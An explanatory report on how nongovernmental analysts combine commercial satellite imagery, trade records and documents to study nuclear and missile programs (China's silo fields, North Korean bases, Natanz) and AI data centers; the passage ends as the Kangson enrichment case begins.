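# Nongovernmental open-source analysts: how they combine satellite imagery, trade data and documents, and what they can reveal about AI programs

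## Who are the analysts, and what evidence do they combine?

An open-source analyst draws conclusions only from information that the public can legally obtain or buy. States watch one another's weapons programs with their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Think tanks, university centers, nonprofits and newsrooms lack these tools, so they work from commercial satellite pictures, trade and company records, and whatever governments and firms publish about themselves. Krawec (2025), in *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, a primer for new analysts, counts purchased data as open so long as the access is legal and ethical.

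Few of these sources prove much on their own, so the groups use fusion, combining different kinds of evidence about one site, company or shipment so that each checks or extends the others. For example, an image may show a large building with heavy cooling equipment, while a permit names the owner and a customs record lists the goods delivered there.

### The groups

The longest-established groups study nuclear weapons and missiles. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945, and it now publishes estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals. Korda (2026), who works there, explains in *Eyes in the Sky* that its analysts draw on budget documents, treaty disclosures and records obtained through freedom-of-information requests, which they read alongside satellite images. In 2010, two of the federation's researchers had estimated that the United States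 had 5,100 warheads when the Obama administration declassified the actual number, 5,113. Analysts call this kind of later direct knowledge ground truth, and they seldom get such a clear check on their estimates.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of Middlebury College, is the largest nongovernmental organization working against the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to its founder, Potter (2026), in *Message to the Middlebury Community from CNS Director Dr. William C. Potter*. Middlebury is closing its graduate institute's programs in Monterey, California, but keeping the center. The Institute for Science and International Security, a smaller group in Washington, concentrates on countries with secretive nuclear programs, including Iran, Pakistan and North Korea. In *Commercial Satellite Imagery Analysis for Countering Nuclear Proliferation*,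 its staff members Albright, Burkhard and Lach (2018) credit nongovernmental imagery work with helping the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, build its case for visiting suspect sites.

Two groups specialize in North Korea. Beyond Parallel is a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea* reports locating 13 of an estimated 20 missile bases that the government has never declared. 38 North, a publication of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, regularly publishes imagery reports on the country's nuclear and missile sites.

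These groups are less separate from governments than the label "open source" suggests. For its study of one North Korean base, *Undeclared North Korea* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2025) combines 35 satellite images with declassified documents and interviews with defectors and officials. According to a footnote, Bermudez first came across the base's name in conversations with defense and intelligence officials in the 2010s. Readers who want to know what outsiders can find without official help have to look for footnotes like this one.

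Other groups follow goods, companies and money. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit, maps smuggling and sanctions-evasion networks. According to its *About Us* page, illicit traders leave records because they use the same shipping, communications and banks as everyone else. C4ADS (2023) reported holding 1.9 billion records from 510 sources, including corporate, trade, court and property registries. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense think tank in London, has done similar work on North Korean shipping and on the foreign electronics in Russian weapons.

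AI is the newest subject for these analysts. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, opened its Frontier Data Centers Hub in November 2025. The hub covers more than a dozen very large sites, and Epoch AI estimates their power partly from the cooling equipment visible on roofs and in yards. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to model data centers but sells the results privately, so the public cannot check them.

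Newsrooms also buy satellite images, often mainly to illustrate stories. Their main advantage is their reporters, who can phone an engineer or go to a facility's gate. Skill in interpreting imagery is scarcer than reporting skill. Korda says that most nongovernmental experts, including him, are self-taught, and he worries that untrained newcomers will publish careless findings.

### Satellite images

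Electro-optical imagery records reflected sunlight and looks like a photograph taken from above. Its resolution is the ground distance that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* reproduces a scale that professional interpreters use to rate images by what they can pick out. The table below pairs examples from that scale with prices from *Buying Satellite Imagery* (2024), a list published by the reseller Land Info.

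| Resolution | What a trained interpreter can make out | Price per square kilometer, archive / new |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Runways as distinct from taxiways at a large airfield; a big clearing in dense forest | Free, from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites |
| 1 m | A car in a parking lot; the gaps between railcars | $4 / $8 |
| 50 cm | The spare tire on a medium-sized truck; a tank as distinct from a small support vehicle | $8–15 / $16–25 |
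| 30 cm | Individual railroad ties; details of the hinge on a missile silo door | $22.50–25.50 / $32.50 |

These examples are a best case, because the scale is based on the smallest separation at which two objects can be distinguished, which is larger than one pixel.

Satellite images with ten-meter resolution can show construction. In October 2024, a free Sentinel-2 image of a data center site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, showed the outline of the plot and a dark line inside it. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a road. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a resolution of 50 cm or better for identifying equipment, and the small fans on some cooling units are clearly visible only in images sharper than 30 cm.

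Minimum order sizes make new satellite images expensive, even though the price per square kilometer is low. The satellite operator Vantor (formerly Maxar, and before that DigitalGlobe) sells new images in blocks of at least 25 square kilometers, so one new 30 cm image costs at least $812. Its European competitor Airbus has a 100-square-kilometer minimum for new images, which brings the price to $3,250. Monthly images of one site at Vantor's minimum price would cost nearly $10,000 a year, before the 80 percent surcharge Vantor applies to 30 cm images of some high-demand areas. A small nonprofit can perhaps afford to monitor a handful of sites this way, but not a whole country.

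Korda recalls that the best resolution analysts could get and afford in 2010 was about one meter, enough to see an aircraft on a runway but not to identify its type. The Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation* lists a satellite already launched in 2008 with a resolution of 41 cm, but American rules forbade the sale of anything finer than 50 cm, so operators had to blur their sharper images. In 2014 the US government lowered the limit to 25 cm, as SpacePolicyOnline's *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery* reported, and a 31 cm satellite launched that August. Resolution has improved less since then than the marketing implies. Vantor's newest satellites, from 2024 and 2025, have a resolution of 34 cm, though Korda counts several providers that now reach 25 cm or better. Airbus (2026) plans to offer images of about 20 cm from satellites that start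 launching in 2028. Vantor plans satellites with the same resolution, along with a fleet of more than ten 40 cm satellites that could revisit a place every 15 minutes, according to Via Satellite's *Vantor Introduces New Satellite Classes for High Resolution Imaging, Frequent Revisits* (2026).

Optical satellites cannot see through roofs, however sharp their images are. Cloud, smoke and darkness also block their view, and trees can too. Bermudez and colleagues found that North Korea had planted vegetation over the entrances to hardened missile shelters, which are now hard to find except in winter. Analysts usually turn to older images, because builders have to leave a site open while they work on it. An archive image from those months may show a tunnel mouth, a reactor vessel or the floor plan of a data hall that is now hidden.

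Synthetic aperture radar can image the ground through cloud and in darkness. The satellite sends out radar pulses as it flies and combines the echoes from many points along its path, which gives a much sharper picture than its small antenna could produce from one spot. If it later repeats the same path, software can compare the two sets of echoes and mark where the ground surface has changed, a method called coherent change detection. In Korda's example, a photograph of a road into a military facility shows only that the road exists, while the radar comparison shows that something, possibly heavy vehicles, disturbed it between the two dates. The comparison does not show what any vehicles carried. Radar images look nothing like photographs, so analysts need separate training to read each.

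### Records, documents and leaks

A trade record is a customs declaration or shipping document that names the goods, sender, receiver, value and date. Customs offices sort goods by the Harmonized System, an international list of numeric product codes. Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, point out that each state collects its own trade data and decides whether to publish them. Much of the published data consists of totals by country and product, which can reveal a sudden jump in trade but not who was trading. Records of single shipments do name companies, and data vendors sell them for some countries. C4ADS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, used machine learning to search such records, covering millions of transactions, and found previously unidentified companies of nuclear concern, according to NTI's *Machine Learning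 Boosts Capacity to Expose Illicit Nuclear Trade, New Study Finds*.

The product codes are a weak point. Governments designed them for tariffs and statistics, and they match export-control lists poorly. The heading for computers covers both laptops and AI servers, and the finer international codes beneath it do not distinguish servers containing restricted chips from ordinary ones. A trader can also enter the wrong code.

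Company registers list directors, addresses and, in some countries, shareholders. Investigators use them to link firms that look unrelated, for instance through a shared director or telephone number. The most important person to identify is the beneficial owner, who ultimately owns or controls the company regardless of whose name is on paper, but many registers do not record that person. WCO News' *Using open data to combat transnational criminal networks* recommends tax registries, property listings and court documents as further sources.

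Tenders and permits are useful because officials write them for reasons unrelated to analysts. A tender invites bids for equipment or building work that somebody wants to buy, and a permit records what a builder may install. In Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its data center, but photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 by April 2025. Comparing the permit with the photographs revealed the excess, and xAI began removing turbines after public complaints. However, tenders and permits only describe plans, and planned equipment often arrives late or not at all.

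State media reveal more than governments probably intend, though analysts see only the footage the state chooses to show. A short Chinese military video led one of Korda's colleagues to a missile training area with unusual inflatable domes. Those domes later helped analysts find China's new silo fields.

Leaks and witnesses tell analysts where to look, and analysts can then check the story against satellite images. Lewis describes two cases in *Commercial Satellite Imagery*. In the first, villagers in Myanmar told a newsweekly that the government had razed their homes to build an arms factory. The government denied it and arrested the journalists. Lewis and colleagues at the James Martin Center bought images of the site and found a huge factory that looked exactly like the military's other plants. In the second case, the source was better placed than the villagers but was wrong. A former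 IAEA official told the Associated Press in 2009 that Syria was building a plant to enrich uranium. Independent analysts matched the building to photographs of a textile factory that East Germany had supplied, and a German reporter eventually interviewed the engineer who had run the project.

### AI chips, data centers and export controls

An AI chip is a processor that does a great many simple calculations at once, which suits the repetitive arithmetic inside an AI model. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Its H100 came out in 2022, and analysts commonly state computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match it.

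Developers need large numbers of these chips to train a model and to run it for millions of users, and they install them in data centers, buildings full of connected servers. One H100 can draw about 700 watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling also need power. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis has 200,000 GPUs and a published capacity of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, somewhat more than an average American home uses. Because some of a site's power goes to cooling, analysts separate its total power from its IT power, the part available to the computers.

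The Federation of American Scientists uses "hyperscale" for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and Meta has announced a one-gigawatt site. A load of that size usually needs equipment that is hard to put indoors. Transformers in a fenced yard step down the grid's voltage, backup diesel generators stand in rows beside the halls, and chillers or cooling towers with large fans release heat into the air. Satellite images often show this machinery, though not the chips. But some Amazon designs show no clear cooling equipment from above, sites in hot countries may enclose their substations, and a small data center inside an existing building may have no distinctive features.

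Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to export its most advanced AI chips to China. The stated reason is that such chips help build military and surveillance systems, and China cannot yet make equally good ones in comparable numbers. The government has changed the performance limits and exceptions several times, so whether a shipment was legal depends on the chip and the date. Sales to some other countries also need a license; in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. Such controls create a motive for diversion, which means sending goods to a user or country other than the one declared.

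### From cue to publication

An investigation usually starts with a lead, such as a leak, a video or a place name, that tells the analyst where to look. The analyst then scans free satellite images at ten-meter resolution for new construction, and pays for a sharper image only after finding something. Krawec recommends this approach mainly to save money.

Analysts then compare what they have found with known signatures, the visible or documentary features that tend to mark one kind of facility or activity. Krawec works through the example of a Chinese fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more plutonium than it consumes. Published designs suggest a windowless concrete building 40 to 50 meters long, probably with a domed roof, a ventilation stack and channels for seawater. The images match this description well. They show no plume of steam, but this doesn't mean the reactor is off, because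 it is cooled with liquid sodium and its stack would give off no visible vapor even at full power. Someone who knew satellite images but not reactors could easily have reported it as idle, since a missing plume suggests a shutdown at many other power plants.

The analyst then looks for a source that does not depend on the first. For the reactor, Krawec compared the satellite view with a photograph from the ground and an older image that showed the reactor vessel before the roof went on. Analysts can easily overestimate how independent their sources are. Three news stories and a database entry may all be based on one company press release, in which case their agreement adds no evidence beyond the release itself.

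Analysts should state how confident they are in their published findings, using words such as "possible", "probable" or "likely", though newspapers tend to drop these words when they repeat a number. Krawec judges that at least one reactor at the site is running, chiefly because water is flowing out of it. Bermudez and colleagues write that the North Korean base they studied "likely" houses six to nine intercontinental missiles, but they also say there is no reliable information about the unit's organization or size. Their estimate is based largely on how comparable units are thought to be organized.

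In an invented example, a provincial utility posts a tender for a 200-megawatt substation beside a farming village, which prompts an analyst to check free satellite images. They show that a rectangle of fields near the village turned to bare soil last spring. The analyst buys an archive image at 50 cm resolution, for $375 at the minimum order, and sees two long flat-roofed halls with rows of generators along the walls and banks of large fans. A warehouse would have loading bays and wouldn't need the fans, but a factory might need that much power and cooling. The analyst therefore checks shipment records and finds that a firm at the same address imported 60 industrial chillers and a large consignment of servers. The company register lists the firm's owner as a cloud-computing business. The analyst publishes the finding that the site is very likely a data center and can probably draw between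 100 and 200 megawatts, and notes that the evidence does not show which chips are inside.

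## How were hidden missile bases and silo fields found?

In the summer of 2021, analysts using public satellite images found three fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern China. A silo is an underground shaft that holds a missile upright, ready to launch. China had about 20 silos in service at the time, and the new fields had room for about 320 more. Those 320 are over twice as many as Russia operates and, by Korda's count, only about 130 fewer than the United States has.

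### Jilantai

In January 2019 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that a unit of the Rocket Force, the military branch that operates land-based missiles, had held an exercise with its new DF-26 missile somewhere in the northwest. A military television channel, CCTV-7, had shown the launchers driving along highways and through mountain streams. Hans Kristensen, Korda's colleague, matched scenes from the footage to satellite images and placed the convoy on a highway outside Jilantai, a town in Inner Mongolia. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese DF-26 Missile Launchers Deploy To New Missile Training Area* (2019) describes how he then searched the surrounding desert in three online image services and bought sharper images of the places that looked interesting. He mapped more than 100 launch pads, a support base and a landing strip along a 90-kilometer corridor.

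Kristensen's January account doesn't mention silos or inflatable domes, though retellings, including Korda's, tend to include them in this first discovery. He described the first silo that September, in the Federation of American Scientists' *New Missile Silo And DF-41 Launchers Seen*. Builders had put a roof over the site in 2018 and taken it off in May 2019, and a satellite then photographed a shaft five or six meters across beside a 30-meter loading pad. The silos for China's old DF-5 missile are eight or nine meters wide and have large exhaust vents, because the DF-5's liquid fuel needs protection from the heat of launch. The new shaft was narrower and had no vents, so Kristensen suggested that it was for a solid-fuel missile. He also stressed that no official had confirmed that it was a silo. The Pentagon credited his find in its 2020 report on the Chinese military.

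By February 2021, Kristensen had counted at least 16 silos at a missile training area in China. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*, he searched free Sentinel-2 images, which are updated every five days, and used a paid subscription only for a closer look. Builders had started the newest 11 silos in the previous few months and covered them with what looked like tents or inflated bubbles instead of solid sheds. Kristensen thought a couple of new silo clusters might follow elsewhere in China. At that point, the first big field had already been under construction for eleven months.

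### Yumen, Hami and Ordos

Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center who had worked with Jeffrey Lewis on a list of Rocket Force units, was the first to notice that field. In June 2021 he spotted rows of domes like those at Jilantai in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. The Washington Post's June 30 story, which also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021), reported 119 silos. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) counted 120.

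They used images from Planet, a company whose small satellites photographed the area almost daily at a resolution of three meters. A six-meter silo lid would fill only about three pixels in such an image, but the domes over the silos were much larger. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* gives the area of one dome as about 4,125 square meters, enough to fill more than 450 pixels. The domes sheltered the work from sandstorms and from winter cold that can crack fresh concrete, and the builders presumably also wanted to keep satellites from photographing the shafts. The domes did hide the details of construction, but they made the sites far easier to find.

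The layout also helped identify the site. Each dome stood about three kilometers from its nearest neighbor, across roughly 700 square miles of desert. A few images from before the domes went up showed circular excavations. Trenches, presumably for cables, ran from each of several half-buried buildings to ten of the sites, and Lewis and Eveleth took these buildings to be launch-control centers. They also corrected their earlier statement to reporters that construction began after February 2021, because older images showed work from March 2020 that they had overlooked.

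Korda found the second field the next month, also in Planet images, and the New York Times reported the find on July 26. The field lies near Hami in Xinjiang, 380 kilometers northwest of Yumen according to Shephard's *China splurges on yet more missile silos*. Construction had begun only in February, so the 110 silos in Kristensen and Korda (2021) were a projection of what the field might eventually hold.

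In August, Rod Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute reported the third field, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia. The institute belongs to the US Air Force's Air University, so this was not a nongovernmental discovery, although open-source groups often count it as one. Lee's paper, *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, describes a similar pattern of spacing, excavation and domes. He used Sentinel-2 images with ten-meter resolution, which are free to anyone. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) gives an early count of at least 29 silos, 13 of them under domes. By the following May, Faust (2022), in *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields*, counted 319 silos across the three fields, which implies that Ordos had grown to about 90.

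Lewis and Eveleth wrote that nobody could have found Yumen without frequent images covering a wide area. A high-resolution image covers about 30 square miles, so an analyst would need more than 20 of them to cover the field, and would first have to know where it was. Lee's discovery suggests that coverage mattered more than Planet's extra sharpness, at least for someone who already knew what a dome looked like. Knowing what to look for also made the later searches much quicker. Construction at Yumen had been going on for about fifteen months when the public learned of it, compared with about five months at Hami and about three at Ordos.

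Faust, of Johns Hopkins University, tried to predict where China might build a fourth silo field. He measured what the first three had in common, then searched a map of China for flat land that was bare or scrubby, within 81 kilometers of a railway, and with bedrock at least 25 meters down. He found eight places to watch. The depth requirement depends on a guess about which missile the silos were for, and that guess now looks doubtful.

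### Silos or wind turbines?

The Chinese government did not say what the sites were. Its Foreign Ministry told reporters it was not aware of the situation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021). Global Times, whose exercise report had started Kristensen's search, wrote that some people in China thought the silos might be foundations for wind turbines, and added that no official source had confirmed this.

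The best version of the argument came from Godzilla, an anonymous member of an online defense forum, in *China Ballistic Missiles and Nuclear Arms Thread*. Godzilla pointed out that the Yumen area is part of a huge wind-power development and that the sites form two clusters, of about 50 and 70, each of which would suit a 200-megawatt wind farm. By the poster's rule of thumb, developers space turbines about 15 rotor diameters apart, which is about 2.5 kilometers for 165-meter rotors, compared with about 3 kilometers between the domes.

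The wind-farm objection was reasonable in July 2021. The spacing fit both silos and turbines, and a wind-farm contractor might also want to pour concrete under cover. The case for silos rested mostly on the match with Jilantai, where satellites had photographed parts of a silo lying outside one of the shelters. A radar satellite also imaged one of the Yumen domes that month, since radar can penetrate the fabric. The image showed the frame of the dome's airlock and some sort of activity at the center, but not enough to tell whether a silo was being built there.

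The question was settled when the builders took down the domes. By late 2021 they had removed more than 40, at least 29 of them at Yumen. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the domes had covered an apparent hatch on a raised mound, with a few small buildings and an access road with turns wide enough for a missile transporter. The sites at Jilantai looked the same once their domes were gone. The federation's analysts also examined real turbine sites in the region. From a distance, the turbines form a similar grid with much shorter spacing, but sharper images show much smaller structures that look nothing like silos. The analysts did find signs that turbines might be built between the silos at Yumen. Some American silos also have wind turbines nearby.

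The claim has persisted even though the domes are gone. Pearls and Irritations' *The mirage of China's offensive nuclear strategy*, an opinion article written some time after these images came out, repeats that the domes most likely covered turbine foundations. It also objects that the silos are much closer together than the ten kilometers it considers necessary. The article gets Korda's first name wrong and doesn't mention the hatches.

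American officials had accepted the finding months earlier. US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, posted a link to the New York Times story on Hami and wrote, "The public has discovered what we have been saying all along." On August 12 its commander, Admiral Charles Richard, called the construction a "strategic breakout." The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* reported that he also welcomed more such work from outsiders.

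Strategic Command's confirmation is some evidence for the finding, because the command has access to classified satellite images and would have been embarrassed if the site had turned out to be a wind farm. But it also had an interest in the finding. Defense officials had been warning for several years that China would at least double its stock of warheads, and they had given the public no details to support this. Richard said that "commercial satellite imagery" had discovered the fields (The Washington Times, 2021), so he was partly repeating the analysts' own evidence. The bare hatches are stronger evidence, because anyone can buy the pictures and look.

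### What the silos contain

The images showed that China was building silos, but not what it would put in them. The analysts have a weaker record on the silos' contents.

Lewis and Eveleth thought the silos were probably for the DF-41, China's newest large solid-fuel missile, because the Pentagon had reported that China seemed to be considering putting it in silos. The Pentagon now says that China has loaded older DF-31-type missiles into silos in the new fields, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*.

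Analysts disagreed more about the number of missiles. In the late 1970s the United States planned to build 4,600 shelters for 200 MX missiles and move the missiles among them, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter. Lewis suspected that China was doing the same at Yumen, where the layout resembled the American plan. Eveleth was neutral. Kristensen and Korda had doubts about this explanation after more fields were found, because one large field would have been enough to confuse an attacker.

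Later evidence is consistent with both explanations. In its 2024 report, the Pentagon said that China had loaded at least some of the silos. In December 2025, *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields* (Ali, 2025) cited a draft Pentagon report that put the number at more than 100. That is about a third of the silos, so China could be playing a shell game or could still be filling them. Outside analysts have little way of checking the figure, because a closed silo looks the same from above whether or not it holds a missile. Commercial satellites have photographed an apparent missile loading at Jilantai, but counting missiles this way would require a satellite to pass over each of hundreds of silos during loading.

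Even a silo with a missile in it may hold no warhead, because China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report that development of the three fields continues. But they judge that only about 34 warheads might have been mounted on missiles across the entire Chinese force in January 2026, and they call that figure very uncertain.

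A count of silos doesn't establish the size of an arsenal, because silos can be empty. In 2021, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, a Swedish group that tracks weapons stockpiles, estimated that China had 350 warheads, so many people took 300 new silos to mean a huge increase. The arsenal probably is growing fast, and US intelligence thinks it may reach 1,000 warheads by 2030, but that forecast needs other evidence, such as how much plutonium and enriched uranium China can make. The silos are even weaker evidence of motive. Kristensen and Korda listed eight possible reasons for building them, from fear of an American first strike to national prestige, and thought that several probably applied.

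### Unfamiliar structures in 2026

Analysts have kept watching the fields and the training area, and they keep finding structures they can't identify. In May 2026, Reuters published images of more than 80 launch pads and three octagonal compounds in the desert near the Hami silos. Others had already documented the octagons, but not the extent of the pads around them. Three analysts who studied the images for Reuters thought the pads could serve mobile missile launchers or air-defense batteries, and that some other facilities might be for electronic warfare or satellite communications.

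In July, analysts found two hardened structures with rectangular sliding roofs at Jilantai. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *New Silo Type Built at 1st Test and Training District in Jilantai* describes them as evidence of a launch system of unknown type that seems able to fire several missiles. Trevithick (2026), in *Mysterious Rectangle 'Silos' Spotted At Sprawling Chinese Missile Test Base*, measured the roofs in Planet images at about 20 meters by 6.5 meters.

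Eli Tirk, who wrote the institute's study, based his identification mainly on depth. A September 2022 image shows that one of the pits was about 12.5 meters deep before the builders covered it. He estimates the finished space is 6.4 to 11.8 meters deep. A DF-5 intercontinental missile needs a silo about 40 meters deep, so the pits seem too shallow for missiles of that class. A medium-range DF-21 is roughly 10 meters long and would fit if the true depth is near the top of his range. Shorter missiles would fit easily. Tirk thinks the most efficient arrangement would be a block of vertical launch tubes, like those on a warship, which could fire conventional missiles at Taiwan or at American bases in the region with little warning.

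Most of this could still be wrong. If the builders dug deeper after September 2022, the site could hold larger missiles. Tirk considers whether it is meant for missile-defense interceptors, but notes that the Rocket Force isn't known to have a major role in missile defense and that the site has no visible radars. Trevithick adds that the structures might house something other than launchers, or might be test equipment that China never means to deploy. Nobody has publicly established which missiles the site would hold, how crews would load them, or whether China plans to build more.

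Analysts had been mapping the site since 2019, and the outside of the structures was nearly complete by late 2023, but the first public description came more than two and a half years later. Lee had taken about three months to find the Ordos field. He was looking for domes he had already seen at three other places, whereas nobody had a visual signature for a sliding rectangular roof over a shallow pit.

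### North Korea's missile bases

North Korea's missile bases give analysts much less to search for. They are small and mostly sit in narrow dead-end valleys, with few large buildings or paved roads. The launchers stay in tunnels. Bermudez and colleagues warn that the bases don't look like those in the United States, Russia or China, so an analyst scanning images of the whole country could easily miss one.

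Analysts looking for North Korea's missile bases started from the names of reported sites. Joseph Bermudez began collecting information on the country's missile forces in 1985 from defectors, officials and press reports. These sources named more than 65 missile bases, but Bermudez and his co-authors concluded that only about 15 to 20 were real. Some newspapers had mistaken air-defense sites for missile bases, and others had repeated one another until a single claim looked like several. Many reports gave only the nearest town or the county, in varying spellings. By November 2018, Bermudez and his co-authors had located 13 bases, between about two-thirds and nearly nine-tenths of the estimated total. Because that estimate relies on the same kinds of sources, a base that no defector or official ever mentioned would be missing from both numbers.

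The Sinpung-dong base, which Bermudez and colleagues described in August 2025, is a fuller example of the method. It lies in a mountain valley 27 kilometers from the Chinese border. They think eight place names in press reports probably all refer to it, and three of those look like spellings of one village's name. After settling on the valley, they traced its history through older images. A declassified American spy-satellite photograph from 1984 shows only farming and logging. Checkpoints appear at the mouth of the valley around 2005. Images from December 2011 show two tunnel entrances under construction, and one from December 2014 shows two concrete shelters being built into the mountainside. Trees planted by the army now hide the shelters, so an analyst who started with a recent summer image would probably have seen only a wooded slope and some barracks.

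The interviews and press reports suggested where to look, and satellite images showed that a large military compound had grown up there, with the kinds of tunnels and shelters expected at a missile base. The images were less useful for identifying the type of missile. The size of a tunnel entrance limits which launchers can drive through it, but the openings at Sinpung-dong are big enough for every known North Korean launcher. The case for intercontinental missiles therefore rests on the interviews and the comparison with other units.

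They say they could not work out the purpose of two open structures with earth banks, each about 25 meters long. The structures first looked to them like tunnel entrances, but the construction was wrong for that. They then considered emergency launch positions of a kind the United States used early in the Cold War. The structures have not changed since 2014, and they now accept that these may be unfinished warehouses.

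### The dispute over Sakkanmol

The CSIS study of Sakkanmol, the first base in the series, caused a political row when it was published in November 2018. The base houses short-range missiles near the South Korean border. Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un had met in Singapore five months earlier, and talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons had stalled. The New York Times wrote that the bases suggested a "great deception".

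The South Korean president's office replied the next day that the study contained "nothing new". A spokesperson said the North had never promised to dismantle Sakkanmol and had never deceived Trump, according to NK News' *"Nothing new" in Monday's CSIS report on North Korean missile bases*.

Seoul had the stronger argument about deception, because no agreement required the North to list or close its short-range missile bases. The CSIS pictures were from March 2018, before the summit, so they could not have shown the North breaking a promise made there. The word "undeclared" was easy to misread, because in arms control a declaration is a formal list that a state hands over under an agreement. Bermudez told Jung, in *North Korea's Sakkanmol missile base still of great threat*, that he and his co-authors had meant the word only in its general sense. In their study, they made the more modest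 point that any final disarmament deal would presumably have to cover these bases.

Nobody disputed that the base existed. Seoul volunteered that the base held short-range missiles, which Bermudez took as confirmation of his findings. Both governments said they had already known of the sites and were watching them. Strategic Command gave a similar reply to the Hami discovery three years later. These replies may well be true, and they don't contradict the analysts' claims, because what an intelligence agency already knows can still be new to voters, legislators and other governments. The replies are also hard to check, since an agency that had missed a base would have reason to say the same.

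The confirmation from Seoul is also weaker than it looks because Bermudez's interviewees included government and intelligence officials. If some of what he knew about Sakkanmol came from them, their governments were partly confirming their own information.

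## How were secret uranium enrichment sites identified?

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to around 4 percent for typical reactor fuel and around 90 percent for a bomb. This is usually done with gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules move outward, leaving a slightly higher share of uranium-235 near the middle. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe hundreds together into a cascade that enriches it a little further at each stage.

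A working reactor is much easier to recognize from above, because it has to get rid of a lot of heat. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) describes how the agency could tell that a new North Korean reactor had started up in late 2023: there was steam and melting ice where its cooling water ran into a river. A silo has a shaft and a hatch. A centrifuge plant is a large hall with a good power supply and some cooling, and so are a great many factories. (Data centers pose a similar problem, since nobody can tell from the roof what the computers are running.)

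A centrifuge hall does not have to be very large. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and Albright and Hinderstein (2003) estimated in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* that 10,000 units a year would produce enough material for three nuclear weapons annually. North Korean scientists claim about four units a year for each of their centrifuges. Lewis and Lair (2025) think in *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?* that this figure is about right, partly because it fits customs data on parts the country imported in the early 2000s. At that rate, 2,500 centrifuges would provide 10,000 units a year, and they would fit in a building smaller than a typical American supermarket.

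### Natanz

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, revealed that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant near Natanz, in the center of the country. The group called it a fuel fabrication plant, which would turn uranium into fuel for reactors.

The Institute for Science and International Security had only the group's rough description of the location. Its staff searched the archive of the satellite company DigitalGlobe and found an image taken on September 16, about a month after the announcement. The builders had not yet finished roofing the underground halls, so the layout was visible. The institute published its findings on December 12, and CNN reported them the same day. In *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, Albright and Hinderstein (2002) judged that the group had the right location but had probably misidentified the site's purpose.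 They thought it was unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant and "possibly" had an enrichment plant, most likely one using gas centrifuges.

The two largest underground structures each measured about 190 by 170 meters and had very thick walls, presumably to survive an air attack. Six large buildings above ground had no roof vents or skylights, and each pair had its own air-conditioning system. Albright and Hinderstein described these features in March 2003, with the help of a second image from February. By then they also knew that senior IAEA officials had visited on February 21 and found about 160 centrifuges connected in a cascade, with no uranium in them, and parts for another 1,000. The March study identifies one building as a pilot plant and others as assembly workshops, probably based more on the visit than on the images.

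The December judgment is therefore the better test of what outsiders could work out for themselves, although it drew on more than images. The institute also credited "confidential sources" and did not describe what they had contributed.

US agencies may well have known about Natanz before the opposition group spoke, since the excavation was enormous and American satellites could photograph it. The institute's two accounts don't establish what the agencies knew or when, but they show that officials were paying attention before the images came out. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, had already asked to visit, and Iran called off a trip he had planned for the week they came out. By March, US government sources were telling reporters that the walls were more than two meters thick.

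Albright and Hinderstein estimated that the halls had room for about 50,000 centrifuges, allowing one square meter for each. A weapons program would need far fewer, so the size supported Iran's statement that it wanted to make fuel for power stations. But Iran could also have used a small part of such a plant to make bomb material. Analysts can therefore identify an enrichment plant without knowing how highly its owners intend to enrich uranium.

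### Finding Kangson

In November 2010, North Korea showed a working centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear center, to visitors from Stanford University, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The visitors concluded that there had to be another plant, because North Korea must have tested its centrifuge cascades before building this one. North Korea's purchases abroad also suggested another plant. According to *Revisiting Kangsong* (Albright, 2018), governments tracking these orders saw them peak in 2002 and 2003 at a level that would have supplied 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges, several years before the Yongbyon plant existed.

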